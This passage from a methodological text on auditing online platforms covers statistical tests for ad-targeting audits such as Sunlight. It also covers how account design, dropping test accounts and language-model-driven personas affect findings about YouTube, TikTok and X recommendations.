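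The error can be very large if the placements are not independent. Suppose an auditor fills the accounts in identical pairs, and an advertisement reaches both accounts in five pairs, all of which hold the same email. The formula treats these as ten independent matches and gives a p-value of 0.0000001. But the auditor made only five random placements, so the correct p-value is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, which is some 3,000 times larger. Neither correction can fix this. Even the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for tests that depend on one another, requires each p-value to be valid.

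### Advertisements in Gmail and on the web

The emails in the Gmail study consisted of single keywords or short phrases. Some were about products such as televisions and cars, and others were about sensitive subjects such as religion, sexual orientation and health. The team sent them from 30 other accounts and then requested advertisements from Google the way Gmail did, going through every email in every account ten times. The study ran for 33 days, until Google shut down Gmail's advertisements on 10 November 2014.

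In that time the accounts received 19,543 different advertisements, shown about 25 million times in total. Sunlight classed 2,890 of the advertisements, or 15 per cent, as targeted. If the 5 per cent false discovery rate held for the whole list, up to about 145 of those would be expected to be false. The true share of targeted advertisements could still be higher than 15 per cent, because Sunlight can rarely confirm a link for an advertisement that reached only a few accounts.

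Sunlight linked some advertisements to emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation and financial difficulty. A Gmail help page had stated that Google would not target advertisements using such information. According to Lecuyer and colleagues, the findings appear to contradict that statement, though Sunlight cannot identify who was responsible for the targeting or determine whether it was intentional. Sunlight detected no targeting on several other sensitive topics, including fatal diseases.

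The second study looked at advertisements across the web. The team added each website to each browsing profile with a probability of one half, had each profile visit ten pages from each of its sites, and recorded the advertisements on those pages. The paper's table of datasets lists 798 profiles, 263 websites and 19,808 advertisements for the main dataset, but its description of the experiment gives 200 profiles, the number the table lists for a smaller dataset. Sunlight classed 931 advertisements, about 5 per cent, as targeted, and these accounted for 37 per cent of all showings.

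Many of these links could have arisen without anyone using the profile's browsing history. The team collected advertisements only from the pages that a profile visited, so an advertisement that ran on a single website could reach only the profiles assigned to that site. Of the targeted advertisements, 73 per cent appeared only on the site they were linked to. Visiting the site did cause the profile to see the advertisement, but in the same way, reading a printed magazine causes someone to see the advertisements in it.

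A subscription offer from *The Economist* is better evidence that someone did use it. Sunlight linked the offer to visits to the magazine's website, with a corrected p-value of 0.0007. The offer appeared in 77 profiles but never on that website. Advertisements appeared away from the content they targeted more often in Gmail, where half of the targeted advertisements appeared beside other emails at least 48 per cent of the time.

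### Scale against confidence

A method that produces more candidate links can end up with fewer confirmed ones. Lecuyer and colleagues compared Sunlight's logistic regression with XRay's set-intersection algorithm as the first stage, using one day of the Gmail data. Set intersection produced 3,282 candidate links, 836 of them with p-values below 0.05. Logistic regression produced 928, with 486 below that threshold, but after Holm's correction it had 80 per cent more links left than set intersection.

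Every weak proposal makes the correction stricter for the strong ones. Take an advertisement that reached ten test accounts, all of which fit a rule with two emails. The p-value is about 0.00004. If this is the smallest p-value, Holm's correction raises it to 0.03 among 928 proposals and to 0.12 among 3,282, so the same evidence counts as a finding only in the first case.

On the web data, set intersection still had more confirmed links after the milder Benjamini–Yekutieli correction than logistic regression, the more cautious method. However, its links were worse at predicting which profiles would see an advertisement.

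Larger audits face the same difficulty whichever method they use, because more advertisements mean more tests. The two web datasets show how much this can cost:

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 200 | 798 |
| Websites tested as inputs | 84 | 263 |
| Advertisements | 4,867 | 19,808 |
| Proposed links with p below 0.05, uncorrected | 88% | 75% |
| After Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | 74% | 46% |
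| After Holm correction | 61% | 21% |

Lecuyer and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between how many links an audit can propose and how confident auditors can be in them. The number of tests only partly explains the drop, because the larger dataset had a smaller share of low p-values even before correction.

Correcting for many tests makes links hardest to detect for rare advertisements. With emails placed at a probability of 0.2, each further test account that matches a one-email rule divides the p-value by five. If a perfect match ranks first among 928 proposals, the advertisement must have reached at least seven test accounts for the link to survive Holm's correction. An eighth would be enough for nearly 20,000 proposals. Links for widely shown advertisements can therefore remain significant when many more tests are added, but an advertisement that reaches only three test accounts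 has too few matches to pass. In the web study, the median advertisement appeared only three times.

### Accuracy compared with XRay

Lecuyer and colleagues measured Sunlight's precision and recall on data from XRay's tests of Amazon and YouTube, using the companies' own explanations as the correct answers.

| | Sunlight precision | XRay precision | Sunlight recall | XRay recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
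| Amazon | 100% | 81% | 46% | 78% |
| YouTube | 100% | 93% | 52% | 68% |

All the links that Sunlight reported with high confidence were correct, but it missed about half of the real ones. An advertisement may therefore have been targeted even if Sunlight reported no link for it. Both datasets were small, with 51 accounts for Amazon and 45 for YouTube, and splitting them left few accounts for the test.

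The team had no such answers for Gmail or the web, so they examined 100 advertisements whose links remained significant after Holm's correction and judged whether each link made sense. They put precision at 95 per cent for Gmail and 96 per cent for the web, but warned that such judgements are unreliable. One link they marked as wrong was between a luggage company's advertisement and an email about ordering cheap drugs online. The advertisement had appeared 437 times over three days, almost always beside that email, so the targeting may have been real even though nobody could explain it.

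Lecuyer and colleagues hoped to ease the trade-off by having Sunlight run further experiments on its most plausible links. An auditor could pick 20 promising links from a first round and test only those on new accounts. Holm's correction would then raise a second-round p-value of 0.0007 to at most 0.014, instead of 0.69. The auditor would have to act quickly, though, because the advertisements might stop running before the second round began.

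## How the design of an account's behaviour changes the answer

A test account on a video or social media site builds up a history through its actions, so the auditor needs a behaviour policy, a rule that determines what the account watches, likes, follows or ignores. In a scripted design, the auditor fixes this rule in advance. Other designs replay real users' histories or let a language model choose. A scripted account might watch 100 conservative videos for 30 seconds each and then play whatever YouTube suggests next. The auditor could just as reasonably have chosen 20 videos, full viewing or a different next step, and some of these changes would alter the finding.

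### A scripted audit with 100,000 accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 test accounts to test whether YouTube steered partisan users towards videos that matched their politics or were extreme. Their figures are for YouTube before late 2023.

The team divided the accounts into five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 randomly chosen videos from its assigned category for 30 seconds each. To place a video on the scale, the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had mentioned it and counted how many prominent figures on the left (L) and on the right (R) those users followed:

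slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the users followed 90 figures on the right and 10 on the left, the video scored 0.8, and a score of 0.6 or higher counted as very right.

After this training, each account recorded the recommendations on its YouTube homepage. It then opened a randomly chosen training video and followed the "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. Google required phone verification for each account, so the researchers left the accounts logged out and used cookies to keep each one's history.

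The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5 per cent of the very-right accounts and very left for 58 per cent of the very-left ones. As the accounts followed recommendations, the share of very-right videos shown to very-right accounts rose by 37 per cent, with no comparable rise for the very-left accounts. The videos themselves became only slightly more extreme; the average slant of the very-right videos, for example, went from 0.77 to 0.79. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic supplied 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36.1 per cent of accounts were recommended at least one video from them.

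That last figure depends on how many steps the script runs for each account. If 2 per cent of recommendations came from such channels and an account saw one recommendation at each step, independent of the others, about 10 per cent of accounts would see a recommendation from one of these channels within five steps and 33 per cent within 20. The accounts also accepted every suggestion, whereas a real user might skip an extreme video. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what would happen if users followed the recommendations.

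They tried other training mixes on smaller groups of just over 30 accounts. For accounts that watched only Fox News or only MSNBC, the first recommendation almost always matched the channel's politics. Accounts that watched 40 per cent very-left, 40 per cent very-right and 20 per cent centrist videos got mostly right-leaning recommendations. The team saw this as further evidence of a right-wing bias in YouTube's algorithm. In the same year, Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that the algorithm leaned left.

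### Which choices mattered on YouTube

In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) point out that these two audits differed in how accounts kept their history, how long they watched and which video they started from. To measure how much such choices matter, the researchers changed one at a time.

Each account in the study watched 32 training videos, opened a starting video, and then followed recommendations for ten steps, opening one video at each step. YouTube listed at least 40 recommendations beside each video, and everything an account watches can change what it sees next, so mapping every route would take at least 40¹⁰ accounts, or about 10¹⁶. The team instead followed five routes. One always took the top recommendation, one always took the bottom one, and three took preselected routes in between. The team calls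 the result a recommendation tree.

For most comparisons they built four trees with each configuration, running the two sets at the same time. They then asked whether trees from different configurations differed more than trees from the same one. They compared the average number of views, the titles and descriptions of the recommended videos, and the diversity of channels, which they measured by entropy:

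H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recommendations that come from channel i. With 40 recommendations, H is 0 bits if they all come from one channel and about 5.3 bits if they come from 40 different ones.

| Choice compared | Extra difference in average views, millions (95% interval) | Other significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure or popular training videos, popular start | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) | None |
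| Obscure or popular training videos, obscure start | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) | Content |
| Obscure or popular start, popular training videos | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) | Content |
| Obscure or popular start, obscure training videos | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) | Content, channels |
| Watch history cleared or kept | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) | Content |
| First or tenth step | 5.86 (5.04 to 6.67) | Content, channels |
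| Top or bottom recommendation | 0.16 (−0.65 to 0.98) | Content |
| Logged in or cookies only | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) | None |
| Clicking a video or loading its address | 0.02 (−0.59 to 0.64) | None |
| Watching 100% or 50% | −0.29 (−0.86 to 0.28) | None |
| Watching 50% or 25% | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) | None |
| Watching 25% or 10% | −0.85 (−2.10 to 0.43) | None |

Changing the one starting video had a larger estimated effect on views than changing all 32 training videos. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias, meaning that what an account watched last matters most. However, the comparison favours the starting video, because the two starting videos differed in both subject and popularity, while the two training sets covered the same subjects and differed mainly in popularity. The experiment also can't separate the effect of popularity from that of subject, because it used only one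 popular and one obscure starting video.

How far along the trail the researchers looked made the largest difference. Recommendations averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million at the tenth. Entropy fell from 4.59 to 3.12 bits, which is like going from 24 equally common channels to about nine. An auditor who recorded only the first step would therefore find more popular and varied recommendations than one who recorded only the tenth. Chandio and colleagues write that taking the top or the bottom recommendation made no significant difference, but their own figures show a significant difference in content.

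Three shortcuts had no statistically significant effect: relying on cookies instead of paying $8 a month for each account, loading a video's address instead of programming a mouse click, and watching only part of each video. This does not show that the shortcuts are equivalent to the methods they replace, especially with only four trees on each side of the comparison. To claim equivalence, an auditor would need to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

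With a limit of one million views, cookies, loading addresses and watching half of each video all pass, but the shorter viewing times do not. The interval for watching 50 against 25 per cent of each video is so wide that the experiment could have missed an effect larger than that of replacing every training video. These tests used only popular training videos and a popular starting video, so the substitutes may work less well for an audit of fringe content.

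Chandio and colleagues suggest that partial viewing works because YouTube counts a view after about 30 seconds, and sometimes after ten seconds. Ten per cent of a five-minute video is 30 seconds, but ten per cent of a 20-second clip is only two, so the result may not carry over to short videos.

Clearing the watch history changed the recommendations, apparently by removing much of the effect of training. Auditors might therefore be able to reuse accounts after clearing them, although traces of the old history may remain. The team compared cleared accounts with trained ones but not with new ones, so the results don't rule out such traces.

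### Establishing an interest on TikTok

How long an account watches seems to matter more on TikTok. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits in early 2025, using accounts that watched videos with chosen hashtags for longer than other videos. Watching these videos for half their length, or twice through, had little effect on the feed, but watching them four times through had a strong effect. Some earlier scripts had made accounts watch a smaller share of relevant videos than of irrelevant ones, which could have signalled the wrong preference to TikTok.

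The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos did. But when they requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, although the viewing history was almost complete. Likes and follows that ordinary users made through the website were missing too, while those made in the mobile app appeared. If TikTok never registered the actions, the experiment provides little evidence of how much a follow influences the feed. A script's log records only what the account tried to do, so auditors should compare it with the platform's record where they can get one.

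An account's mix of interests also affects what it is shown. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, several of the same researchers gave each of 68 accounts driven by language models one of three kinds of starting history. One group of 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 videos about flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or American politics. Cooking videos came to dominate their feeds, and even political videos were rare.

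Another 32 accounts trained only on the contested subject, though they still watched and liked any cooking video that came up later. The eight accounts trained on American politics received 5,117 political videos over 15 days, and political videos outnumbered cooking videos throughout. The eight trained on climate change received six climate videos in all. An auditor might therefore conclude that TikTok keeps politics out of people's feeds after running only the first group, or that it fills feeds with politics after running only the politics accounts in the second.

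Four more accounts were trained on both sides of American politics and received mostly left-leaning videos. Accounts trained on one side had mostly received videos that matched, with no drift towards either side. The four accounts trained on both sides ran about four months later, so political events may explain some of the difference.

### Following too few accounts, or stopping too soon

On a network such as Twitter, the auditor also decides whom an account follows and how far it scrolls. In spring 2020, Bartley and colleagues audited Twitter with eight accounts that each followed 55 to 59 others, and recorded at least 15 tweets per session. Bandy and Diakopoulos recorded 50 that same spring. These numbers had little basis in how people use Twitter, where three quarters of users followed more than 150 accounts.

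Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, tested such settings on a simulated platform. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded 16.7 million displays of tweets and which of them the volunteers liked or retweeted. From these records, the researchers trained models to predict how a user would respond to a tweet. They then simulated 15 days of timelines for 6,363 real French Twitter accounts. Each user got one feed with the newest tweets first and another that ranked tweets by an engagement score:

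score = P(like) + P(retweet)

One way to compare the feeds is by the age of the tweets in them.

| Design of the audit | Median age, newest first | Median age, ranked by engagement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 10 to 100 accounts | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Follows a realistic number | 0.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Reads 10 tweets per session | 0.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
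| Reads 50 tweets per session | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours | 3.4 hours |

An account that follows few others soon runs out of new tweets, so its newest-first feed includes older ones and looks more like the ranked feed. Short sessions make the two feeds look more different, because the first few tweets in a newest-first feed are very recent. An audit with short friend lists and short sessions therefore contains two errors that partly cancel, and its results can't show which is larger. The paper states once that following few accounts may exaggerate the difference between the feeds, but these figures and the paper's own discussion suggest that it reduces the difference.

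Session length also changed the measured difference in author diversity between the ranked and newest-first feeds. In ten-tweet sessions, the effective number of authors, calculated from entropy as for the YouTube channels, was 40 per cent lower in the ranked feed. In realistic sessions, with a median of 30 tweets, it was 30 per cent lower.

The choice of whom the accounts represent can also change the conclusion. When the researchers divided the simulated users by their politics, the ranked feed mostly favoured politicians the user already agreed with. Compared with the newest-first feed, it showed far-left users, for instance, 42 per cent more tweets from communist members of the French parliament and 31 per cent fewer from the centrist governing party. Across all users, it showed tweets by far-right members 70 per cent more often, a larger increase than for the left, which on its own looks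 like a bias to the right. An auditor whose accounts all leaned one way could easily mistake the favouring of like-minded politicians for a bias in the platform.

A simulation lets researchers keep the ranking rule fixed and give the same user both feeds, so any change in the result must come from the design of the audit. It cannot show how large the error was in a real audit of Twitter. The simulated score gave likes and retweets equal weight and ignored other signals. The feeds contained only tweets that a user's friends had posted or shared in the previous 18 hours, which limits how large the age gap can get, and the ranking did not learn from one session to the next. The simulation also increased the reach of politicians' tweets by 12 to 108 per cent, whereas Twitter's researchers reported increases of more than 100 per cent throughout. The direction of the friend-list error is more likely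 to apply to Twitter than its size, because an account with fewer friends has fewer new tweets under any ranking rule.

### Checking that the platform has learned

If a platform shows trained and untrained accounts the same output, either it does not personalise that output or the training had no effect on anything it personalises. To tell these apart, an auditor can check whether the training changed something else, such as the recommended videos, before measuring the output of interest.

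In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) used 25 accounts to test whether TikTok showed left-leaning and right-leaning users different comments under the same video. They trained ten accounts as left-leaning and ten as right-leaning, and left five untrained. In a pilot, accounts only watched large numbers of partisan videos, and their feeds barely changed. In the main experiment, each trained account searched for five partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watched ten videos from each, every day for three days.

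The researchers then requested each account's recommended videos without playing them, so that the check would not train the accounts further. They collected about 60 videos per account and labelled them by hand. An account passed if more than 35 per cent of its videos were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the opposing side. Accounts that failed got up to two extra days of training. Thirteen of the 20 passed at once and four more passed after extra training, leaving nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts.

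The rule was loose. An account with 12 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning videos out of 60 would have passed as left-leaning, while one with 20 left-leaning videos and no other political ones would have failed. The actual feeds leaned much more clearly to one side than the rule required. On average, the left-leaning accounts received 45 per cent left-leaning videos and 5 per cent right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning accounts received 41 per cent right-leaning and 6 per cent left-leaning. Since both groups moved towards their own side, a general slant in TikTok's recommendations can't explain the result.

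The accounts then opened 65 politically neutral videos about the 2024 presidential election. All of them saw almost the same comments, but on more than a quarter of the videos the order differed noticeably more between groups than within them. On five videos with enough comments from both sides, there were some signs that right-leaning accounts saw right-leaning comments nearer the top. The pattern for left-leaning comments was mixed. The check had shown that TikTok recognised the accounts' politics, which makes the similarity of the comments stronger evidence that TikTok does not select comments by political leaning.

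### The risk in dropping accounts that fail

Yan and Wu excluded the three accounts that never passed. Whether an account passes depends partly on how TikTok responds to it, so the accounts that remain may be the ones that TikTok personalises most strongly. If training changed the comments by 10 points for 17 accounts and not at all for the other three, the average effect would be 8.5 points, but an auditor who dropped the three would report 10.

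Dropping accounts can even make an effect appear where none exists. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) analyses the same practice in survey experiments, where researchers often discard people who fail a question about what they have just read. It shows that this can bias a comparison even if equal proportions fail in each group, because the kinds of people who fail may differ between groups.

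Suppose an auditor trains ten accounts as left-leaning and ten as right-leaning, and the training has no effect on the comments they see. Half of each group happens to connect to a data centre that shows everyone more left-leaning videos and comments, and the other half connects to one that shows everyone more right-leaning ones. Accounts connected to the first centre see six left-leaning comments in the top ten, and accounts connected to the second see four.

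| | Left-trained accounts that pass | Right-trained accounts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning data centre | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Right-leaning data centre | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Seven accounts pass in each group. When all 20 accounts are included, both groups average five left-leaning comments. Among those that pass, the left-trained accounts average 5.4 and the right-trained accounts 4.6, so the auditor would report an effect of training that does not exist.

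The simplest remedy is to keep every account in the group the auditor assigned it to. The comparison then measures the effect of attempting the training, whether or not the platform learned from it. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on American attitudes to nuclear weapons with 2,733 people and kept those who failed the check. The original study's main conclusion held, with stronger evidence than when they left those people out. Dropping participants can therefore hide an effect as well as create a false one.

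An auditor who wants the effect only among accounts that would pass under either kind of training can calculate a range for it. Some of the left-trained accounts that passed might have failed if they had trained as right-leaning. At most, their share is

share to remove = (failure rate in the other group) / (pass rate in this group)

In the example this is 0.3/0.7, or three of the seven accounts. The left-trained group averages 5 without its three highest values and 6 without its three lowest. The right-trained group averages 4 and 5 after the same removals. The effect therefore lies between 0 and 2, a range that includes the true value of zero. For Yan and Wu's accounts, the calculation would mean removing two of the nine left-leaning accounts and one of the eight right-leaning ones.

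This range does not account for the extra training that seven accounts received because of how TikTok had responded to them. It also does not help with comparisons against the five untrained accounts, which never had to pass a check. An auditor can avoid both problems by using the check only in a pilot, to find out how much training is usually enough. The auditor then gives exactly that much to each account in a new set, keeps all of them in the analysis, and reports how many the platform seems to have recognised.

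## Separating the platform's response from the user's behaviour

When a test account likes or skips a post, that action affects what the platform shows the account next, and therefore what the account can like or skip afterwards. Auditors call this a feedback loop. Because of it, a feed reflects both the platform's assumptions about the user and what the user has done.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform shows more political posts to younger people. One test account declares an age of 25 and behaves like a conservative. The other declares an age of 60 and behaves like a liberal. Unknown to the auditor, the platform would show these shares of political posts to each combination of age and behaviour:

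| | Declared age 25 | Declared age 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves like a conservative | 30% | 34% |
| Behaves like a liberal | 22% | 26% |

Suppose that declaring a younger age lowers the share of political content an account is shown by 4 percentage points, however the account behaves, and that behaving like a conservative raises it by 8. A younger account that behaves like a conservative is shown 30 per cent political content, and an older account that doesn't is shown 26 per cent. An auditor who sees only these two shares will wrongly conclude that the platform shows more politics to users because they are younger, since the effect of behaviour more than offsets the effect of age.

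The auditor needed two accounts that behaved alike and declared different ages. Real people rarely provide such a pair, because age and politics also influence what they click on. Scripted accounts often have the same problem, since auditors tend to write a different script for each type of user. Morosini and colleagues write the flawed comparison as

E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]

where Y is the outcome, s is the signal (here the declared age) and π is the behaviour policy. Both s and π change between the two terms. Their own estimand, the policy-conditional signal response, changes only the signal:

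Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

In the example, this is 30 − 34 = −4 points for the conservative policy and 22 − 26 = −4 points for the liberal one. On a real platform the two values could differ, so a result for one kind of user may not hold for another.

### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

An auditor can also do the reverse, giving several accounts the same history and then making them behave differently. This helps to show whether recommendations make viewing more partisan than the user's own choices would, which Haroon and colleagues' audit of YouTube left open. Their very-right accounts accepted every suggestion and saw a growing share of very-right videos, but a real viewer with the same history might have chosen even more of them. If 40 per cent of the recommendations are partisan and the viewer would otherwise pick partisan videos 60 per cent of the time, accepting recommendations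 blindly would make that person's viewing more moderate.

*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) used a simulation to show how a recommender could lead users who click at random towards extreme videos, yet reduce how often users who follow their own tastes watch them. The simulation had 600 users, 600 videos and five topics from far left to far right, and its recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched. When users picked at random from the recommendations, those who had started with one far-right video saw the far-right share rise from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. When users picked according to their tastes, they watched far-left and far-right videos less often, on average, than if they had chosen from the whole catalogue with no recommender. Extreme videos appealed to few of the simulated users, so most passed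 them over. The simulation used a single set of parameters and a much simpler recommender than YouTube's, so it shows only that this explanation is possible.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, ran the comparison on YouTube itself in early 2023. They started from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from the roughly 1 per cent of histories dominated by far-right news. For each history, the experiment worked as follows:

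1. Four logged-in test accounts watched the first 60 videos in the order the real person had watched them, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four.
2. One account, the control, went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three accounts, the counterfactual bots, followed a rule for 60 videos. One always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.

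The researchers ran this up to three times for each history, which gave 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. They scored each video by its channel's political leaning, with zero as neutral, and subtracted the rule-following account's score from the control's. A positive gap meant that the real person's choices were more partisan than YouTube's recommendations.

The gap was positive for all three rules. In a regression that controlled for what the accounts had watched in the first phase, it was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.016 for the sidebar. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.08, so the differences are modest. The accounts differed little for centrist viewers, but each extra far-right video in the first phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003. The gap did not grow or shrink as the accounts watched more videos. A further experiment with far-left histories gave similar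 results.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect. The second conclusion has better support than the first. The control account copies the viewing history of a person who used YouTube with recommendations switched on, so some videos in that history may be recommendations the person accepted. If YouTube had helped to create a taste for far-right videos in 2021, the experiment would count that taste as the user's own preference. The results are good evidence that relying entirely on recommendations in 2023 would not have pushed these viewers further than they were already going, but they provide little evidence about how the viewers developed their preferences.

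The imitation was also imperfect. The accounts watched each video for half as long as the real person had, and went through several months of viewing in two or three days. The control's videos came from records that ended in December 2022, while the other accounts chose from YouTube's 2023 recommendations.

A second experiment measured how long YouTube's recommendations reflected an abandoned interest. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist viewer's, but a few far-right videos were still appearing on the homepage after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not. An auditor who changes an account's behaviour and checks only the sidebar could therefore conclude too early that the old behaviour no longer has an effect.

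### Accounts run by language models

Replaying a history keeps behaviour fixed, but it works only if the account can open any item directly. On a social feed the account has to react to whatever appears. Morosini and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4o, choose each reaction. They kept its persona the same while changing what X could see of the user.

The researchers wrote 14 personas. Each combines an age, gender, location, race and level of education, drawn largely from American census figures, with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. One persona is a white woman aged 30 to 49 who lives in New York, has a bachelor's degree and is a "Committed Conservative".

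The plan was to run 80 accounts for each persona, assigned at random to four groups of 20. The baseline group showed X the persona's own details. Each of the other groups changed one signal:

- For location, the account connected through a home internet address in another state. The New York persona moved to Ohio.
- For age, the account gave a different birth date when it signed up. The New York persona became 50 to 64.
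- For gender, the account used a display name typical of another gender.

GPT-4o received the original description in all four groups. In the age group, it still acted as a woman aged 30 to 49, while X was given an older person's birth date.

The headline figure of 1,120 accounts is the number planned. Verification failed for some accounts at sign-up, and 826 went live, or about 15 in each group. Morosini and colleagues argue that these losses can't bias the results, because the accounts in a group are interchangeable. That is true if the failures were unrelated to the signals. Of the 280 accounts planned for each condition, 219 went live in the baseline and 191 in the location condition, so the internet addresses may have caused some of the failures.

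Each account first followed a selection of users from X's page of suggestions. It then had eight sessions a day, each about ten minutes long, from 5 to 28 November 2024, half on the For You feed and half on the Following feed. For every post, the software sent GPT-4o the text, the author and the numbers of likes, reposts and replies. The model returned one of four actions: like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable answer instead of sampling at random. Each post was sent in a separate request, so the model had no memory of earlier ones.

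The prompt required a reaction to at least one post in five, but the accounts reacted to about 63 per cent, reading the replies to 57 per cent and liking 6 per cent. They followed an author only 13 times in more than 240,000 decisions. Few people would open the replies to more than half the posts they see. Morosini and colleagues point out that their comparison of signals requires only a policy that stays the same across groups and is realistic enough for X to personalise the feed, not a perfect imitation of a person.

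A persona can be limited to an interest in one topic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* gave the model a topic, in some cases a stance, and information about each video, such as its description and transcript, and had it predict how an interested user would respond. This is enough to study how a feed reacts to an interest, but an auditor who wanted to simulate a middle-aged conservative and vary the account's displayed age would need a fuller persona.

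### Amplification by content and ideology

To compare the two feeds, Morosini and colleagues calculated the share of each kind of post in both:

amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Kind of post | Share in Following | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
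| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | +3.4% | −11.0% | +38.4% |

The overall figures for left-leaning posts and widely followed authors were not statistically significant. Neither were the figures for left-leaning posts among left-leaning accounts and toxic posts among right-leaning accounts.

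A large relative increase can add only a small amount of content. Toxic posts rose from 3.9 to about 5.4 per cent of the feed, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. Political posts had a much smaller relative increase, but they rose by 5.4 points, from 38 to 43.4 per cent.

X's For You feed amplified right-leaning posts by almost the same percentage for left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. If X had only given people more of what they agreed with, left-leaning accounts should have seen fewer of these posts and more left-leaning ones. But the feed also reduced left-leaning posts for right-leaning accounts, which does appear to match those users' politics.

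The result for toxic posts is harder to interpret, because it may depend on how GPT-4o behaved. If the model, acting as a liberal, often opened the replies to hostile conservative posts, X may have counted this as interest and shown it more such posts. A real liberal who scrolled past them would then have seen fewer. Morosini and colleagues accept that the model's habits may have affected the level of amplification. The comparison also uses only eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced it.

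### Effects that cancel across types of user

To measure the effects of age, gender and location, the researchers used a different outcome, which they call algorithmic lift. This is the share of a kind of post in the For You feed minus its share in the Following feed, in percentage points. They used a difference rather than a ratio because an account might see no toxic posts in its Following feed on a given day, and calculating the ratio would then require dividing by zero.

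Across all the personas, 18 effects were estimated, one for each combination of three signals and six kinds of post. Two were significant at the 5 per cent level, about one more than expected by chance. An older age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 points, and a more urban state lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.6 points. Neither effect remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

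An average near zero can hide real effects. If an older age adds 6 points of political content for conservatives and removes 6 points for an equal number of liberals, the average is zero, even though age changes what the platform shows both groups. The team therefore estimated each effect separately for each persona, for a total of 252 effects (14 × 3 × 6). Of these, 26 were significant at the 5 per cent level, about twice the 13 expected by chance.

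How surprising that is depends on whether the 252 results are independent. If they were, the number of false alarms would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, and 26 would be almost four standard deviations above the expected number. But the six outcomes for each persona and signal come from the same accounts, and political, polarising and right-leaning posts overlap. In the extreme case where all six outcomes always moved together, there would effectively be only 42 tests. The standard deviation would then be about 8.5, and 26 would be only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number. The three signals for each persona also share a baseline group, so one unusual baseline could produce several significant results.

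Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory and put more weight on joint tests of whether all 42 effects on one kind of post could be zero. The tests rejected that hypothesis for all six kinds, most strongly for left-leaning posts, where seven of the 42 effects were individually significant. This is better evidence than the count of 26. However, clustered standard errors can be too small when each estimate depends on few accounts, here about 30, which would make the tests reject too easily. A permutation test that shuffled the four conditions within each persona would be a useful check.

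Even if the effects are real, they may not have cancelled out as the example suggests. For the overall estimate, the researchers coded each change of location as a move to a more or less urban state, whereas the separate estimates measure particular moves, such as Alabama to Illinois or Nevada to Texas. If X responded to some other difference between those states, the overall estimate could be close to zero because the coding didn't capture it.

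### Changes that follow from the signal

A fixed behaviour policy does not produce the same actions in every account, because accounts that see different posts will react differently. Suppose that declaring an older age adds 1 point to the share of political posts. The account reads some of the extra posts, which leads X to add another half a point, then a quarter, and so on. The final difference is

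1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 points

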